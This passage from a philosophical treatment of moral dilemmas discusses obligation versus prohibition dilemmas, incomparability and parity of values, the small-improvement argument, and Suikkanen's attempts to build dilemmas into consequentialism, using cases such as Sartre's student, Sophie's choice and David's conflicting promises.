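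Later papers mostly support the error theorists on this point but disagree about duality. Streumer and Wodak (2023) maintain in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* that duality is much more contentious than philosophers often assume. Behrens (2024) concludes in *A semantics for moral error theory* that error theory is compatible with a classical logic of moral notions.

Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, tries to keep both error theory and duality by distinguishing two senses of "impermissible". Hamer calls an act strongly impermissible if there is a reason that requires people not to do it, and weakly impermissible if there is merely no reason that justifies it. An error theorist can then accept that every act is weakly impermissible, since this means only that there are no moral reasons. Hamer does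 not use the distinction to define dilemmas, but it applies well to them. Believers claim that all three of David's options are strongly impermissible.

Vallentyne does not need this dispute to be settled, because his concepts apply to clubs as well as to morality. For clubs, the difference between "not permitted" and "forbidden" hardly depends on error theory, since a club that nobody has founded neither permits nor forbids anything.

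The table compares the possible sets of definitions. In each row where dilemmas are possible, no further axiom excludes them.

| How the concepts are defined | Obligation dilemmas | Prohibition dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Duality: "obligatory" means "not permissible to omit", and "forbidden" means "not permissible" | Possible | Possible, in the same situations |
| "Obligatory" means "forbidden to omit", and "forbidden" is basic | Possible | Possible, in the same situations |
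| Gustafsson: "obligatory" means "permissible, and not permissible to omit", and "forbidden" means "obligatory to omit" | Impossible | Impossible |
| Vallentyne, amended: "obligatory" means "permissible, with every alternative forbidden", and "forbidden" is basic | Impossible | Possible |

Only the last row treats the two types differently, by combining a demanding notion of obligation with an undemanding notion of prohibition. An obligatory act must be permissible, but a forbidden act need not have a permissible alternative. Gustafsson makes both notions demanding, and in the first two rows neither is. Vallentyne's reason for the demanding notion of obligation is that it guides action. One could argue that a prohibition with no permissible alternative guides action no better than a weak obligation does, so he should treat obligation and prohibition alike. His best answer is probably the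 club example, in which everyone understands the rule as a prohibition even when a member cannot comply with it.

### Sartre's student and Sophie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dilemmas classifies the case of Sartre's student as an obligation dilemma and Sophie's as a prohibition dilemma. The amended definitions support this classification no better than the 1992 ones do. For the student to face only an obligation dilemma, at least one of his options must not be prohibited. But if he goes to England he abandons his mother, if he stays he abandons the fight, and if he does neither he abandons both. If both obligations hold all things considered, each option involves failing to do something he is obliged to do. One could deny that going is forbidden only by holding that people may sometimes fail to do what they are obliged to do all things considered, and it is hard to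 see what such an obligation would amount to.

Sophie's case is not always described as a prohibition dilemma. The same encyclopedia article introduces her as someone for whom a single precept gives rise to conflicting obligations, and only later classes her situation as a prohibition dilemma. Tanaka (2024), in *The Logical Possibility of Moral Dilemmas in Expressivist Semantics*, uses Sophie to illustrate obligation dilemmas. She is obliged to save one child, and she is also obliged not to, because not saving that child is necessary for saving the other (O(A) and O(not-A)). Tanaka also notes that one can rephrase "A is obligatory" as "not doing A is wrong". Sophie's conflict then becomes "doing A is wrong, and not doing A is wrong", which has the form of a prohibition dilemma.

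Tanaka cites Vallentyne but does not use his distinction. Tanaka keeps duality and asks instead whether one can give up the principle that whatever is obligatory is permissible, so the obligations in the paper are weak ones. Tanaka leaves room for dilemmas because ordinary speakers do not seem to find "A is obligatory, but so is not-A" nonsensical. Von Wright appealed to ordinary language for the opposite conclusion, and neither cites a survey. Tanaka finds the principle difficult to drop within one version of expressivism, the view that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes speakers express by uttering them.

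Some of the works that PhilArchive lists as citing Vallentyne's 1989 paper describe dilemmas only in terms of obligation, and others address only whether some option is acceptable. Nora Heinzelmann's "Conflicting Judgments and Weakness of Will" (2020) describes agents who judge that they ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Gustafsson's "Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?" (2019) requires of any moral theory that, in every choice among finitely many acts, at least one act would comply with it. Heinzelmann writes about how people's judgments conflict and Gustafsson about what a theory allows people to do, so each needs only one of Vallentyne's descriptions.

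On a more charitable reading, the encyclopedia's classification sorts dilemmas by the kind of rule behind them, not by the overall verdict. The student has two duties to act, one to look after his mother and one to join the fight. Sophie seems to face a prohibition. The guard makes her decide which child will be killed, and a mother must not hand over either child to be killed.

Duties to act and bans on acting are easy to confuse when one considers only particular acts. David's duty to keep his promises is also a ban on breaking them, and there seems to be no fact about which of the two it really is. The difference is clearer for kinds of act. According to Gustafsson, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka held that a duty to do a certain kind of act requires at least one act of that kind, while a ban requires that there be none. David can fulfil his duty to call his wife with one call from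 anywhere, but to respect a ban on calling her he must never call her. Gustafsson sets the point aside because he is concerned with individual acts, as Vallentyne is in his 1992 paper. The encyclopedia's classification may therefore make good sense but have little to do with the results in that paper.

Even if dilemmas are sorted by rules, Sophie's case is not purely one of prohibition. The prohibition on handing over a child explains why it would be wrong to choose either child, but not why it would be wrong to refuse to choose, since Sophie then hands over nobody. Refusing seems wrong because both children die when she could have saved one, and this is a failure in a duty to act. Explaining why all three options are wrong by prohibitions alone would require a prohibition on *allowing* one's child to die. Whether there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something is disputed, and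 *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* treats the whole debate about dilemmas as depending on a question of this kind.

Classifying conflicts by their rules is still useful, because the type of rule affects which replies are plausible for opponents of dilemmas. They often reply, as Brink does, that two equally strong duties leave a person with only a disjunctive obligation, to do one thing or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can save either of two drowning people but not both. Few would accuse the rescuer of wrongdoing, whichever person he or she saves. The article adds that some philosophers find this solution less plausible for prohibition dilemmas. That makes sense if the label refers to bans, since someone who must not kill either of two people does not comply by killing only one.

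Sophie's case can look like either example. If we think of her as a mother who can rescue only one child, it seems reasonable to say that she must save one or the other, and the encyclopedia reports that opponents of dilemmas give this answer. If we think of her as picking out a child for the guard to kill, that answer is much harder to accept. Calling her predicament a prohibition dilemma favours the second description without showing that it is right.

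Vallentyne's proof that strong obligations cannot conflict does not apply to this rule-based classification. Two duties to act can conflict, with neither giving way, without any contradiction. If they do, all the person's options are wrong, which in Vallentyne's terms is a prohibition dilemma. The student's case is therefore as logically possible as Sophie's. It would also be odd if logic ruled out his dilemma but not hers only because his rules require actions and hers forbids them.

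## Conflicts of value in which neither side is better

A common explanation of moral dilemmas is that they are conflicts between values that can't be ranked. The case of Sartre's student seems to fit, since looking after a parent and resisting an invader are very different goods. David's case doesn't fit, because both of his duties are to keep a promise. Judging the explanation requires separating conflicts of value from conflicts of obligation.

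Two options involve a *conflict of values* when one is better by one value and the other is better by a different value. A *conflict of obligations* here means a conflict between prima facie obligations. Either kind of conflict can occur without the other.

| | Prima facie obligations conflict | No obligations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Values conflict** | Sartre's student chooses between his mother and the Free French | Someone chooses between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist |
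| **Values do not conflict** | Sophie chooses between her children; David chooses between two promised calls | Someone chooses between two identical bowls of ice cream |

A case can belong in the left-hand column without being a genuine dilemma, since prima facie obligations often conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who defends moral dilemmas, calls cases like Sophie's "symmetrical" because the same consideration supports both obligations. In his "non-symmetrical" cases, like the student's, different values support the two options.

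Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* uses "values" broadly enough to include duties and rights. On that usage, any clash between two different duties is also a clash of values. The classification of Sophie and David in the table stays the same, however, because in each case a single duty applies twice.

### Ways for neither option to be better

In the simplest case, the options are exactly equal in value. Two identical bowls of ice cream are equally good, and Sophie's two ways of saving one child may be equally bad.

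Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Many writers call such options "incommensurable", but Chang reserves that word for things with no common unit of measurement. Her usage is closer to the word's origin in the Pythagoreans' discovery that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. No unit measures both the value of a new car and the value of a donation to Oxfam, yet the donation may be morally better.

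Every comparison is a comparison in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk for taste, though not for writing on a blackboard. In a moral conflict, the relevant respect is something like moral importance, and two options can be incomparable in that respect even if one is cheaper or safer.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argued that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every way of being comparable. She calls the fourth relation being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. But a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could run from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart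 must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". If so, it resembles the paradox in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough grains does. Options on a par are incomparable by the definition above, since neither is better and they are not equal. Chang defines incomparability more narrowly, as the absence of any positive relation between the options, so she counts options on a par as comparable.

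Vagueness might also explain the original comparison. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and if this is one, there is no definite fact about which option is better or whether they are equal. Or there may be a definite fact that nobody knows. Incomparability differs from both because it requires it to be definitely false that either option is better or that they are equal.

### The small-improvement argument

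The main argument for incomparability began in the theory of preferences. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, gave the best-known version about value, using the choice between law and the clarinet. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote a version in which the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars. It has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
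2. The musical career with the extra ten dollars is better than the musical career without it.
3. The musical career with the extra ten dollars is not better than the legal career.

Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Then anything better than the musical career would also be better than the legal career. So by premise 2, the improved musical career would be better than the legal one, which contradicts premise 3. The original careers were therefore not equally good, and by premise 1 neither was better.

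If both careers scored 100, the ten-dollar raise would lift the musical career to perhaps 100.01, making it the better career. Someone who doesn't think ten dollars could settle the choice has to deny that the careers had the same score. The careers can't have had different scores either, because then one would have been better from the start.

All three premises could be true in a slightly richer model. Suppose the legal career rates 9 out of 10 for security and 5 for fulfilment, while the musical career rates 5 for security and 9 for fulfilment. Suppose also that security may reasonably count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the total, and that no weighting in this range is more correct than another.

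| Weight given to security | Law | Music | Music with a raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.44 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.05 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.66 |

The raise increases the musical career's security score from 5 to 5.1. If one option is better than another only when it scores higher on every reasonable weighting, neither original career is better than the other. Music with the raise is better than music without it, but it is not better than law, because law still scores higher when security has a weight of 60 per cent.

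### Is it only vagueness?

The same figures support the chief objection to the argument. Suppose that each weighting is one way of making the vague word "better" precise. At 50 per cent the careers tie, so the raise makes music better than law and premise 3 is false. At every other weighting one career is already better, so premise 1 is false. No weighting, then, makes all three premises true. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes more generally that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vagueness.

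Dorr and colleagues think vagueness explains these cases. They point out that philosophers who describe such cases tend to hedge, writing that we "might claim" that neither option is better, or that there are no "precise truths" about it. People talk about borderline baldness in much the same way, and will even call a man neither bald nor not bald without meaning to contradict themselves.

They also appeal to ordinary inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. This would not follow if the papers could be incomparable, since then neither would be as good as the other. Likewise, a good career is surely better than one that isn't good. But suppose a long series of careers alternates between law and music, improving gradually from bad to good, and each career is incomparable with the next. At some point a career that isn't good comes just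 before one that is, and by hypothesis neither is better. Believers in incomparability must either accept this result or explain why no such series exists. In *In defense of value incomparability*, Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to this second group of arguments and maintain that incomparability is possible.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, argues that arbitrary stipulation can resolve vagueness but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to be settled. But if someone choosing between investment banking and interior design stipulates that banking is better, how the careers really compare remains an open question.

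The contrast is appealing and seems especially clear in moral cases. Nobody would tell Sophie to settle her choice by deciding how to use the word "better". But Dorr and colleagues answer that it is just as hard to decide arbitrarily where "good career" begins to apply in a long series of careers, which seems a clear case of vagueness. Perhaps stipulation feels inadequate whenever a lot depends on the answer.

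John Broome has defended a stronger claim, that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relies on the principle that if it is definitely false that *y* is better than *x*, but not definitely false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. He applies the principle to comparisons of every kind, including weight. Dorr and colleagues, who share his conclusion, reject the principle. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, at a moment when it is unclear whether the crown is yet part of the statue. Broome's principle implies that the statue is heavier than the bronze without the crown and lighter than the bronze with it, as though only some of the crown belonged to the statue. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also questions Broome's argument, and describes a model of value that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

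This dispute matters for moral dilemmas because many opponents of dilemmas think that doing the best one can is always permissible. If the student's case is merely vague, one of his options is at least as good as the others, though it is indeterminate which. If his two main options are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, and he may have no best option.

### Testing Sophie and the student

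Suppose the guard offers Sophie's older child an extra piece of bread if she saves that child. If her two options were exactly equal in value, the bread would make saving the older child better. Most people would probably find it grotesque to think that the bread settles what she ought to do. So, by the small-improvement test, her options were not equal to begin with.

This argument is too quick, because premise 2 requires an improvement in the respect that matters. Sophie's conflict is about what she owes each child, and the bread hardly strengthens her duty to save the older one. A better test would give the older child a slightly higher chance of surviving the camp. Some people will think that this small difference means she should save the older child, which fits the view that her obligations were equally strong. Others will think that she still owes rescue to both children in the same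 way. The test gives no clear result unless one already has a view about how a parent's duty depends on each child's chance of survival.

The depth of her loss also does not show that the options are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin distinguishes incomparability from irreplaceability, which occurs when the option you choose cannot replace what you lose by rejecting the other. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Similarly, saving one child cannot make up for the death of the other, even if the two options are exactly equal in value.

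The student is a better candidate for incomparability. If his journey to England became a day shorter, going would be slightly better than before, but that would hardly settle whether he should go. His uncertainty about reaching the war complicates the test, so suppose he knows that he would serve for two years in a useful but minor post. The shorter journey still doesn't seem to settle the question. Ignorance of his future can't explain this, but he might still not know how much each duty matters, or there might be no precise fact about how much each matters.

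In Sinnott-Armstrong's own example, which Suikkanen describes, the only way to avoid causing a friend considerable pain is to break a promise to that same friend, so nobody has to balance one person's claims against another's. Yet if keeping the promise and sparing the friend seem evenly matched, shortening the pain by a moment need not make keeping the promise better. If conflicts like this were always exact ties, they would be rare, and the slightest change would resolve them. Unresolved conflicts would be more common and more stable if the options could be incomparable.

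### Plural values and the case for dilemmas

Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and none reduces to another, gives many people a reason to believe in dilemmas. As Sayre-McCord presents the reasoning, duties come from sources as different as God and country, or family and freedom, and we have no reason to expect a single scale for measuring their importance. Without such a scale, it makes no sense to call one duty more important than another, so neither can override the other.

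Philosophers have held different parts of this view, but they have not always drawn the same conclusion. Chang cites Thomas Nagel for the idea that utility and obligation are irreducibly different, and for the suggestion that people need practical wisdom to choose without a common scale. Sayre-McCord cites Bas van Fraassen in connection with the idea that one set of considerations can make an action a duty while an independent set forbids it. Van Fraassen also devised a logic for conflicting obligations. Williams's account of conflict requires less, since the two duties need not come from different values.

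Raz was a pluralist about value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that when options are incomparable, people have reasons for both, so either choice is justified. In his example, someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thought this was partly because they regard companionship and money as incomparable. He did not think companionship was worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

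Things without a common unit can still be ranked, as the car and the donation to Oxfam show. The argument from pluralism to dilemmas therefore has a gap even before it reaches obligation, because it infers that duties have no relative importance from the fact that they share no scale. Chang adds that two values may be incomparable in general while particular instances of them are easy to compare. Even if happiness and the pleasures of food are incomparable, achieving a lifelong goal surely contributes more to a good life than a lukewarm cup of coffee.

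Suikkanen makes a similar point about promises and harm. If these values were never comparable, it would be an open question whether to keep an appointment when doing so meant that a friend would be tortured for twenty years. A pluralist who thinks that a particular conflict is unresolved therefore has to show this for that case, rather than infer it from the difference between the values.

### A dilemma from a single rule

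Mill feared that several ultimate principles would approve and condemn the same conduct. Sayre-McCord answers that a theory with only one principle can do the same. His example is a theory whose only rule is that of Vallentyne's imaginary club, that one must never break a promise. David would have no permissible option under this theory even though it contains only one value, so a dilemma does not require more than one value.

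Few people would accept such a morality, and the example isn't meant to show that anybody really faces a dilemma. Sayre-McCord also mentions a more attractive theory, whose only duty is to always respect oneself and others. It too would produce dilemmas if respecting one person ever required failing to respect another, though one might argue that respect, properly understood, never requires this.

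A different rule based on the same value would leave David a permissible option. Suppose morality required people to break as few promises as possible. David would break one promise by calling his wife, one by calling his friend and two by calling neither, so he could permissibly make either call. Both rules concern only promises, and whether David faces a dilemma depends on what the rule requires him to do about them.

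### Unresolved conflicts without wrongdoing

An unresolved conflict of values is not enough for a dilemma. If neither law nor music is the better career, a person can choose either without doing wrong. The same can be true when the values are moral. A donor who can make only one gift might be unable to decide whether relieving hunger or defending political prisoners matters more, but still be permitted to give to either.

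Theories of rational choice disagree about whether a choice between incomparable careers can be justified. On one view, a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as every alternative, so neither career can be justifiably chosen. On a more permissive view, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization, the option need only be no worse than any alternative, so choosing either career is justified. Chang takes a position between these, holding that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, but that options on a par are comparable.

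But even on the strictest of these views, the choice isn't morally wrong. A person who becomes a lawyer without sufficient reason has not wronged anyone. Incomparability creates a moral dilemma only if a further moral rule forbids any option that is not at least as good as every other option.

Letting people choose either way faces a practical objection. Someone could give up the legal career for the musical one, then move to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. If each career is incomparable with the one she leaves for it, each move seems permissible, yet she ends up worse off than she needed to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that careers reward commitment, so the reasons for taking one up are also reasons against constant switching. Broome replies that ending up worse off is not in itself irrational,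 provided that she repudiates her earlier choice. On either reply, the sequence does not show that her first choice was wrong.

Conee (2016), in *A Mysterious Case of Missing Value*, reaches a similar result from the meaning of "ought". He holds that what a person ought to do is whatever is best by the relevant standard. If two routes home are equally good for you, neither is best. There is then no route that you ought to take, but it doesn't follow that you ought to avoid both.

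His harder case is Sally, whose considered values favour life as a sculptor but who would be happier as an accountant. She ought to sculpt by one standard and take up accountancy by another. Conee argues that it makes no sense to ask what she ought to do overall, because nobody can say what value the answer would measure, but Chang thinks that in every genuine choice some consideration applies to both options. Either way, Sally's difficulty is not a moral dilemma, because it doesn't arise from two moral requirements.

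Pluralists can consistently accept all this. Sayre-McCord points out that a theory can recognise incommensurable values and still require only that a person satisfy one or the other of two conflicting duties, as Brink also proposes. The student can then agree that his mother and the Free French represent values that cannot be ranked, and ask whether either choice would be wrong. If his position is worse than the musician's, it is because his mother has a claim on him, whereas nobody has a claim on the musician to play the clarinet.

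## How a theory of value could yield moral dilemmas

The two standards for justifying a choice between incomparable careers can also serve as rules about moral permission, and only the first turns incomparability into a dilemma:

- *Strict rule:* an option is permissible if and only if it is at least as good as every alternative.
- *Lenient rule:* an option is permissible if and only if no alternative is better.

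Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option "optimal" if it meets the strict condition and "maximal" if it meets the lenient one. Every optimal option is also maximal. If the ranking covers every pair of options, every maximal option is also optimal, because if no other option is better than it, it is at least as good as all the others. So the two conditions can give different results only when some options are incomparable.

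### A promise and a friend's feelings

Suppose you have promised to tell a friend what a reviewer thinks of his novel, and the reviewer hates it. You can tell him the truth, say nothing, or invent something worse than the reviewer's real opinion. The pain each option causes is measured in arbitrary units.

| Option | Promises kept | Units of pain caused |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1 | 10 |
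| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Invent something worse | 0 | 20 |

The truth ranks first for keeping promises, and the other two options tie. Silence ranks first for avoiding pain, followed by the truth and then the invention. Suikkanen describes how to combine two such rankings by taking their *intersection*, in which one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in both rankings. The truth is better than the invention in the intersection because it ranks higher in both. Silence is also better than the invention, because it ties on promises and ranks higher on pain. But the truth ranks above silence on promises and below it on pain, so neither is at least as good as the other.

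Under the strict rule, all three options are wrong, so you are in a prohibition dilemma. Neither telling the truth nor saying nothing is at least as good as the other, and the invention is worse than both. Under the lenient rule, with the same values and ranking, only the invention is wrong. You may tell the truth or say nothing, because no option is better than either.

A theorist could get an obligation dilemma from the same ranking by stipulating that telling the truth and staying silent are both required. This can't be strong obligation, because two incompatible actions are never both strongly obligatory. Adding the stipulation to the strict rule produces both types of dilemma at once, since each option is then both required and forbidden.

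Under the strict rule, a tie is not a dilemma. If Sophie's two ways of saving one child are equally bad and refusing is worse, each of the two is at least as good as every alternative, so she may choose either. A theory that derives dilemmas from incomparability could therefore imply that Sartre's student faces a dilemma but Sophie does not, even though many people regard her case as the clearest example.

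### Which rule is right?

Sen defends the lenient rule as a rule of reasoned choice. He imagines a terrorist group that threatens to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent either act but not both. Even after thinking as hard as he can, he may be unable to rank the two or judge them equally bad. He can still sensibly prevent either, so long as preventing either would be better than doing anything else. Sen makes a similar point about Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot work out which of two haystacks is better. Even if one haystack really was better, going to either would have been more reasonable than starving.

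A believer in dilemmas can accept all this and still hold, as in Sophie's case, that the reasonable choice is wrong.

Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that an option is one of the best if no other option is better, and that consequentialism can't forbid one of the best options. Suppose I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain, make it clear that I am speaking strictly, and take you to Salisbury Cathedral. If you later learn that Stonehenge is more impressive, you can complain. But if you learn only that neither sight is more impressive and that they aren't equally impressive either, you have no complaint, because the cathedral still counts as one of the most impressive sights.

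If he is right, consequentialists must use the lenient rule, which always permits something when there are finitely many options. You can start with any option and keep moving to a better one for as long as there is one. If "better than" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), you can never return to an option you have left, so you must eventually stop at one that no other option beats. Non-consequentialists can still forbid one of the best options, but they need a reason other than its value.

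Dreier (*In Defense of Consequentializing*, 2011) objects to the strict rule itself. When neither of two acts is better, he writes, "it is hard to see why that means neither ought to be performed". He thinks a theory with this rule would cut moral concepts off from their role in guiding action. Suikkanen replies that this objection applies to prohibition dilemmas in general, so it is no special problem for consequentialist versions of them.

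That reply seems only half right. In Vallentyne's imaginary club, which forbids breaking promises, a member can explain that each of David's calls is wrong because it breaks a promise. Under the strict rule, telling your friend the truth and staying silent are both wrong because neither is at least as good as the other. That explanation identifies nothing bad about either act that a better alternative would have avoided. So one could accept the club's dilemmas and still agree with Dreier that a gap in a ranking doesn't make anything wrong.

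### Five ways to build dilemmas into consequentialism

Philosophers *consequentialize* a moral theory when they find a version of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts about what is required, permissible and forbidden. Peterson (2008) illustrates this with the Kantian view that lying is always wrong, which a consequentialist can imitate by giving truth-telling a high value and lying a low one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers do this to keep what attracts them to consequentialism while avoiding the utilitarian verdicts that most people find unacceptable. Others, including Dreier, want to show that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory in different notation.

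Dreier's project requires every plausible moral theory to have a consequentialist equivalent, and theories that contain dilemmas are an obstacle. Dreier dismisses theories with prohibition dilemmas as implausible. Suikkanen takes the obstacle more seriously and describes five ways around it. Each way can yield either type of dilemma, depending on the rule one adds. The table lists two versions of satisficing, which judges options by whether they are good enough.

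| Method | Rule for prohibition dilemmas | Rule for obligation dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Options that are unranked against each other are forbidden | Options that are unranked against each other are required |
| Satisficing with a fixed threshold | An option is permissible only if its outcome is good enough | Every option with a good enough outcome is required |
| Satisficing by comparison | An option is permissible only if its outcome is much better than every other, say by 15 per cent | Every option with an outcome almost as good as the best is required |
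| Dual ranking | An option is permissible only if it comes first in both of two rankings | An option is required if it comes first in either ranking |
| Normative variance | An act is wrong if, once someone has done it, an alternative ranks higher | An option is required if it ranks highest given some act the person might do |
| Revised options | Some impossible acts count as options, and they can outrank every possible one | The person must do something impossible, such as keeping two incompatible promises |

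Suikkanen then compares these rules with common-sense views about which situations are dilemmas.

**Incomparability.** If promise-keeping and sparing people pain are always incomparable, the theory implies that there is a dilemma when a demon threatens your friend with twenty years of torture, though there is none according to common sense. A theorist could limit the incomparability to a certain range. But Suikkanen sees no reason to set the limits where common-sense dilemmas begin and end, except that doing so gives the desired verdicts.

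**Satisficing.** Satisficing theories normally make morality less demanding, by permitting options that are good enough but not best. They yield prohibition dilemmas if no option reaches the threshold for being good enough. Suppose someone has tricked you into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy will break his arm, and if you keep pressing, five billion people will die. Normally you may not break someone's arm, so that outcome must be below the threshold, and the theory forbids you to let go. Most people think you must let go. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because one option could still fall slightly below it and the other vastly below it. One could add that letting go is less wrong than continuing to press, but on the ordinary view it isn't wrong at all.

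The rule for obligation dilemmas fails in the opposite way. Under it, none of Sophie's options has a good enough outcome to be required, so she faces no obligation dilemma.

The comparative version handles Sophie's case better. Neither way of saving a child is 15 per cent better than the other, so both are forbidden. But the same rule forbids you to buy any chocolate bar in a shop where none is much better than the rest. Under the corresponding rule for obligation, morality requires you to buy each of the bars that is nearly as good as the best, so whichever one you buy, you fail to do something it requires. A threshold that varied from one situation to another could separate Sophie from the shopper, but Suikkanen can find no independent basis for setting it.

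A dual ranking could order David's outcomes once by how good they are for his wife and again by how good they are for his friend. Each call comes first in one ranking and neither comes first in both, so he faces both types of dilemma. But buying one brand of soap rather than another is better for its makers and worse for their competitors, so this method would make almost every choice a dilemma. Rankings from the point of view of the universe, or of the person choosing, avoid this result. But they produce no dilemma for Sophie, because her two ways of saving a child are equally bad from both points of view.

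Suikkanen notes that dual ranking has the same structure as incomparability, since the intersection of two conflicting rankings leaves options unranked. He also sketches a more refined version that allows a range of exchange rates between two values, like the range of weightings in the choice between law and music. In the case of the novel, suppose that keeping a promise may reasonably count for anywhere from 5 to 20 units of pain avoided. Silence is better than the truth at 5 but worse at 20, so under the strict rule you still face a dilemma. If telling the truth would cause your friend twenty years of agony, silence would be better at every rate and there would be no dilemma.

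This is the most promising ranking-based version, because it explains why the demon's threat makes a difference. Suikkanen suspects that a theorist would have to consult intuitions about dilemmas to decide which rates to allow. That may be too pessimistic, since people have views about how much pain justifies breaking a promise in many cases that nobody calls dilemmas. But this version still needs the strict rule, so it faces Dreier's objection. It also doesn't cover ties, because if David's two promises are equally important, changing the rate at which promises count against pain doesn't affect how the two promises compare.

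Douglas Portmore proposes **normative variance**, in which the ranking of outcomes can depend on which act a person actually does. An example from an early draft of Brown's paper uses a theory that ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of people who actually exist. A couple want a child, but any child they have will strongly prefer never to have existed. They do wrong either way. If they have the child, its preference counts and outweighs theirs, so not having it would have been better. If they don't, there is no such preference to count, so having it would have been better.

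The theory cannot explain David's case in a similar way, because his call does not affect who exists or what anyone prefers. One could simply stipulate that each call is worse once he has made it. Suikkanen replies that we would then need to know what it means for an outcome to be better *relative to an act*, and why anybody should care about that kind of value.

A circular ranking is another way to make every option worse than some alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal in which A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A. This abandons transitivity, which Brown includes in his definition of consequentialism. It also has a strange result for David. If each of his three options is outranked, and no two outrank each other, the three must form a circle. Calling neither person then outranks one of the calls, even though it breaks two promises instead of one.

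Portmore points out that classical utilitarianism already yields a prohibition dilemma if there are infinitely many options. Suppose God promises to make the total utility in the world equal to whatever whole number you name, and zero if you don't name one. Whichever number you name, a larger one would have been better. This is a dilemma even under the lenient rule, because every option is worse than some other option.

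Ordinary dilemmas involve only a few options, so the method adds impossible ones. If calling both his wife and his friend at five counts as an option for David, its outcome is better than that of calling only one of them, so either single call is wrong. Suikkanen says that David also faces an obligation dilemma, because he must call his wife and must call his friend. That conclusion requires a further inference, from a duty to make both calls to a separate duty to make each.

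But there is nearly always some impossible act that would be better than anything a person can do. If all such acts count, everyone does wrong nearly all the time. A theorist could count only acts that are impossible through the person's own fault. That might cover David, who forgot one promise when he made the other, but it leaves out Sophie, who is not to blame for her situation.

### The wrong cases or unsupported assumptions

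Suikkanen concludes that, under ordinary assumptions about value and options, each method yields dilemmas where common sense finds none. Specially chosen assumptions can make the results match common sense exactly, but little supports those assumptions except the match itself. He objects that a principle designed to reproduce our judgments about dilemmas cannot also explain or justify them. He does not object to using intuitions as evidence, which is normal in ethics.

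This conclusion applies to theories that agree with common sense about which cases are dilemmas. Stricter theories are easier to restate. Suppose that broken promises are the only bad thing, and that an outcome is good enough only if the person choosing breaks no promise in it. This satisficing theory forbids exactly what Vallentyne's club forbids, and its threshold doesn't have to be adjusted from case to case. Both the theory and the club's rule forbid breaking one promise even when the only alternative is to break a thousand, which most people would find as hard to accept as the verdict about the button.

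According to Suikkanen, whether his result is evidence against dilemmas depends on two further questions. The first is whether two theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, as Dreier holds. The second is whether we already have good independent grounds for thinking that cases like David's are dilemmas. An example of such a ground is that breaking a promise fails to respect the person it was made to.

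| | No independent grounds for dilemmas | Independent grounds for dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdicts, same theory** | The unsupported assumptions are a reason to doubt that the cases are dilemmas | The grounds also support the assumptions, so restating the theory provides no new test of it |
| **Same verdicts, possibly different theories** | Faults in the consequentialist version need not be faults in the original | Faults in the consequentialist version need not be faults in the original |

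The result is an argument against dilemmas only on the top left position, and even there Suikkanen calls the argument defeasible. That position is hard to maintain for a theory like the club's. The club's rule against breaking promises explains why each of David's calls is wrong, whether or not anyone can translate that explanation into a ranking of outcomes. If a translation needs odd assumptions about value that the original doesn't, the translation is at least as likely to be at fault as the original.

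### Impossible options

Talbot is more optimistic about one of the five methods. He argues that consequentialists should include impossible actions among those they evaluate, and that the other approaches are inadequate. He also argues that a restatement should cover degrees of wrongness and *contrary-to-duty obligations* (obligations about what to do if one is going to violate another obligation), as well as verdicts of "wrong" and "permissible".

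David's case suggests why impossible options might help with all of these. He would keep two promises by calling both people, one by calling only one of them, and none by calling neither. If we measure each option against the impossible ideal of calling both, calling one person is wrong by one broken promise and calling neither is wrong by two. David therefore does wrong whatever he does, but since he can't avoid that, he ought to call someone. The strict rule applied to unranked options implies only that each is wrong, so a separate comparison has to explain why some are worse.

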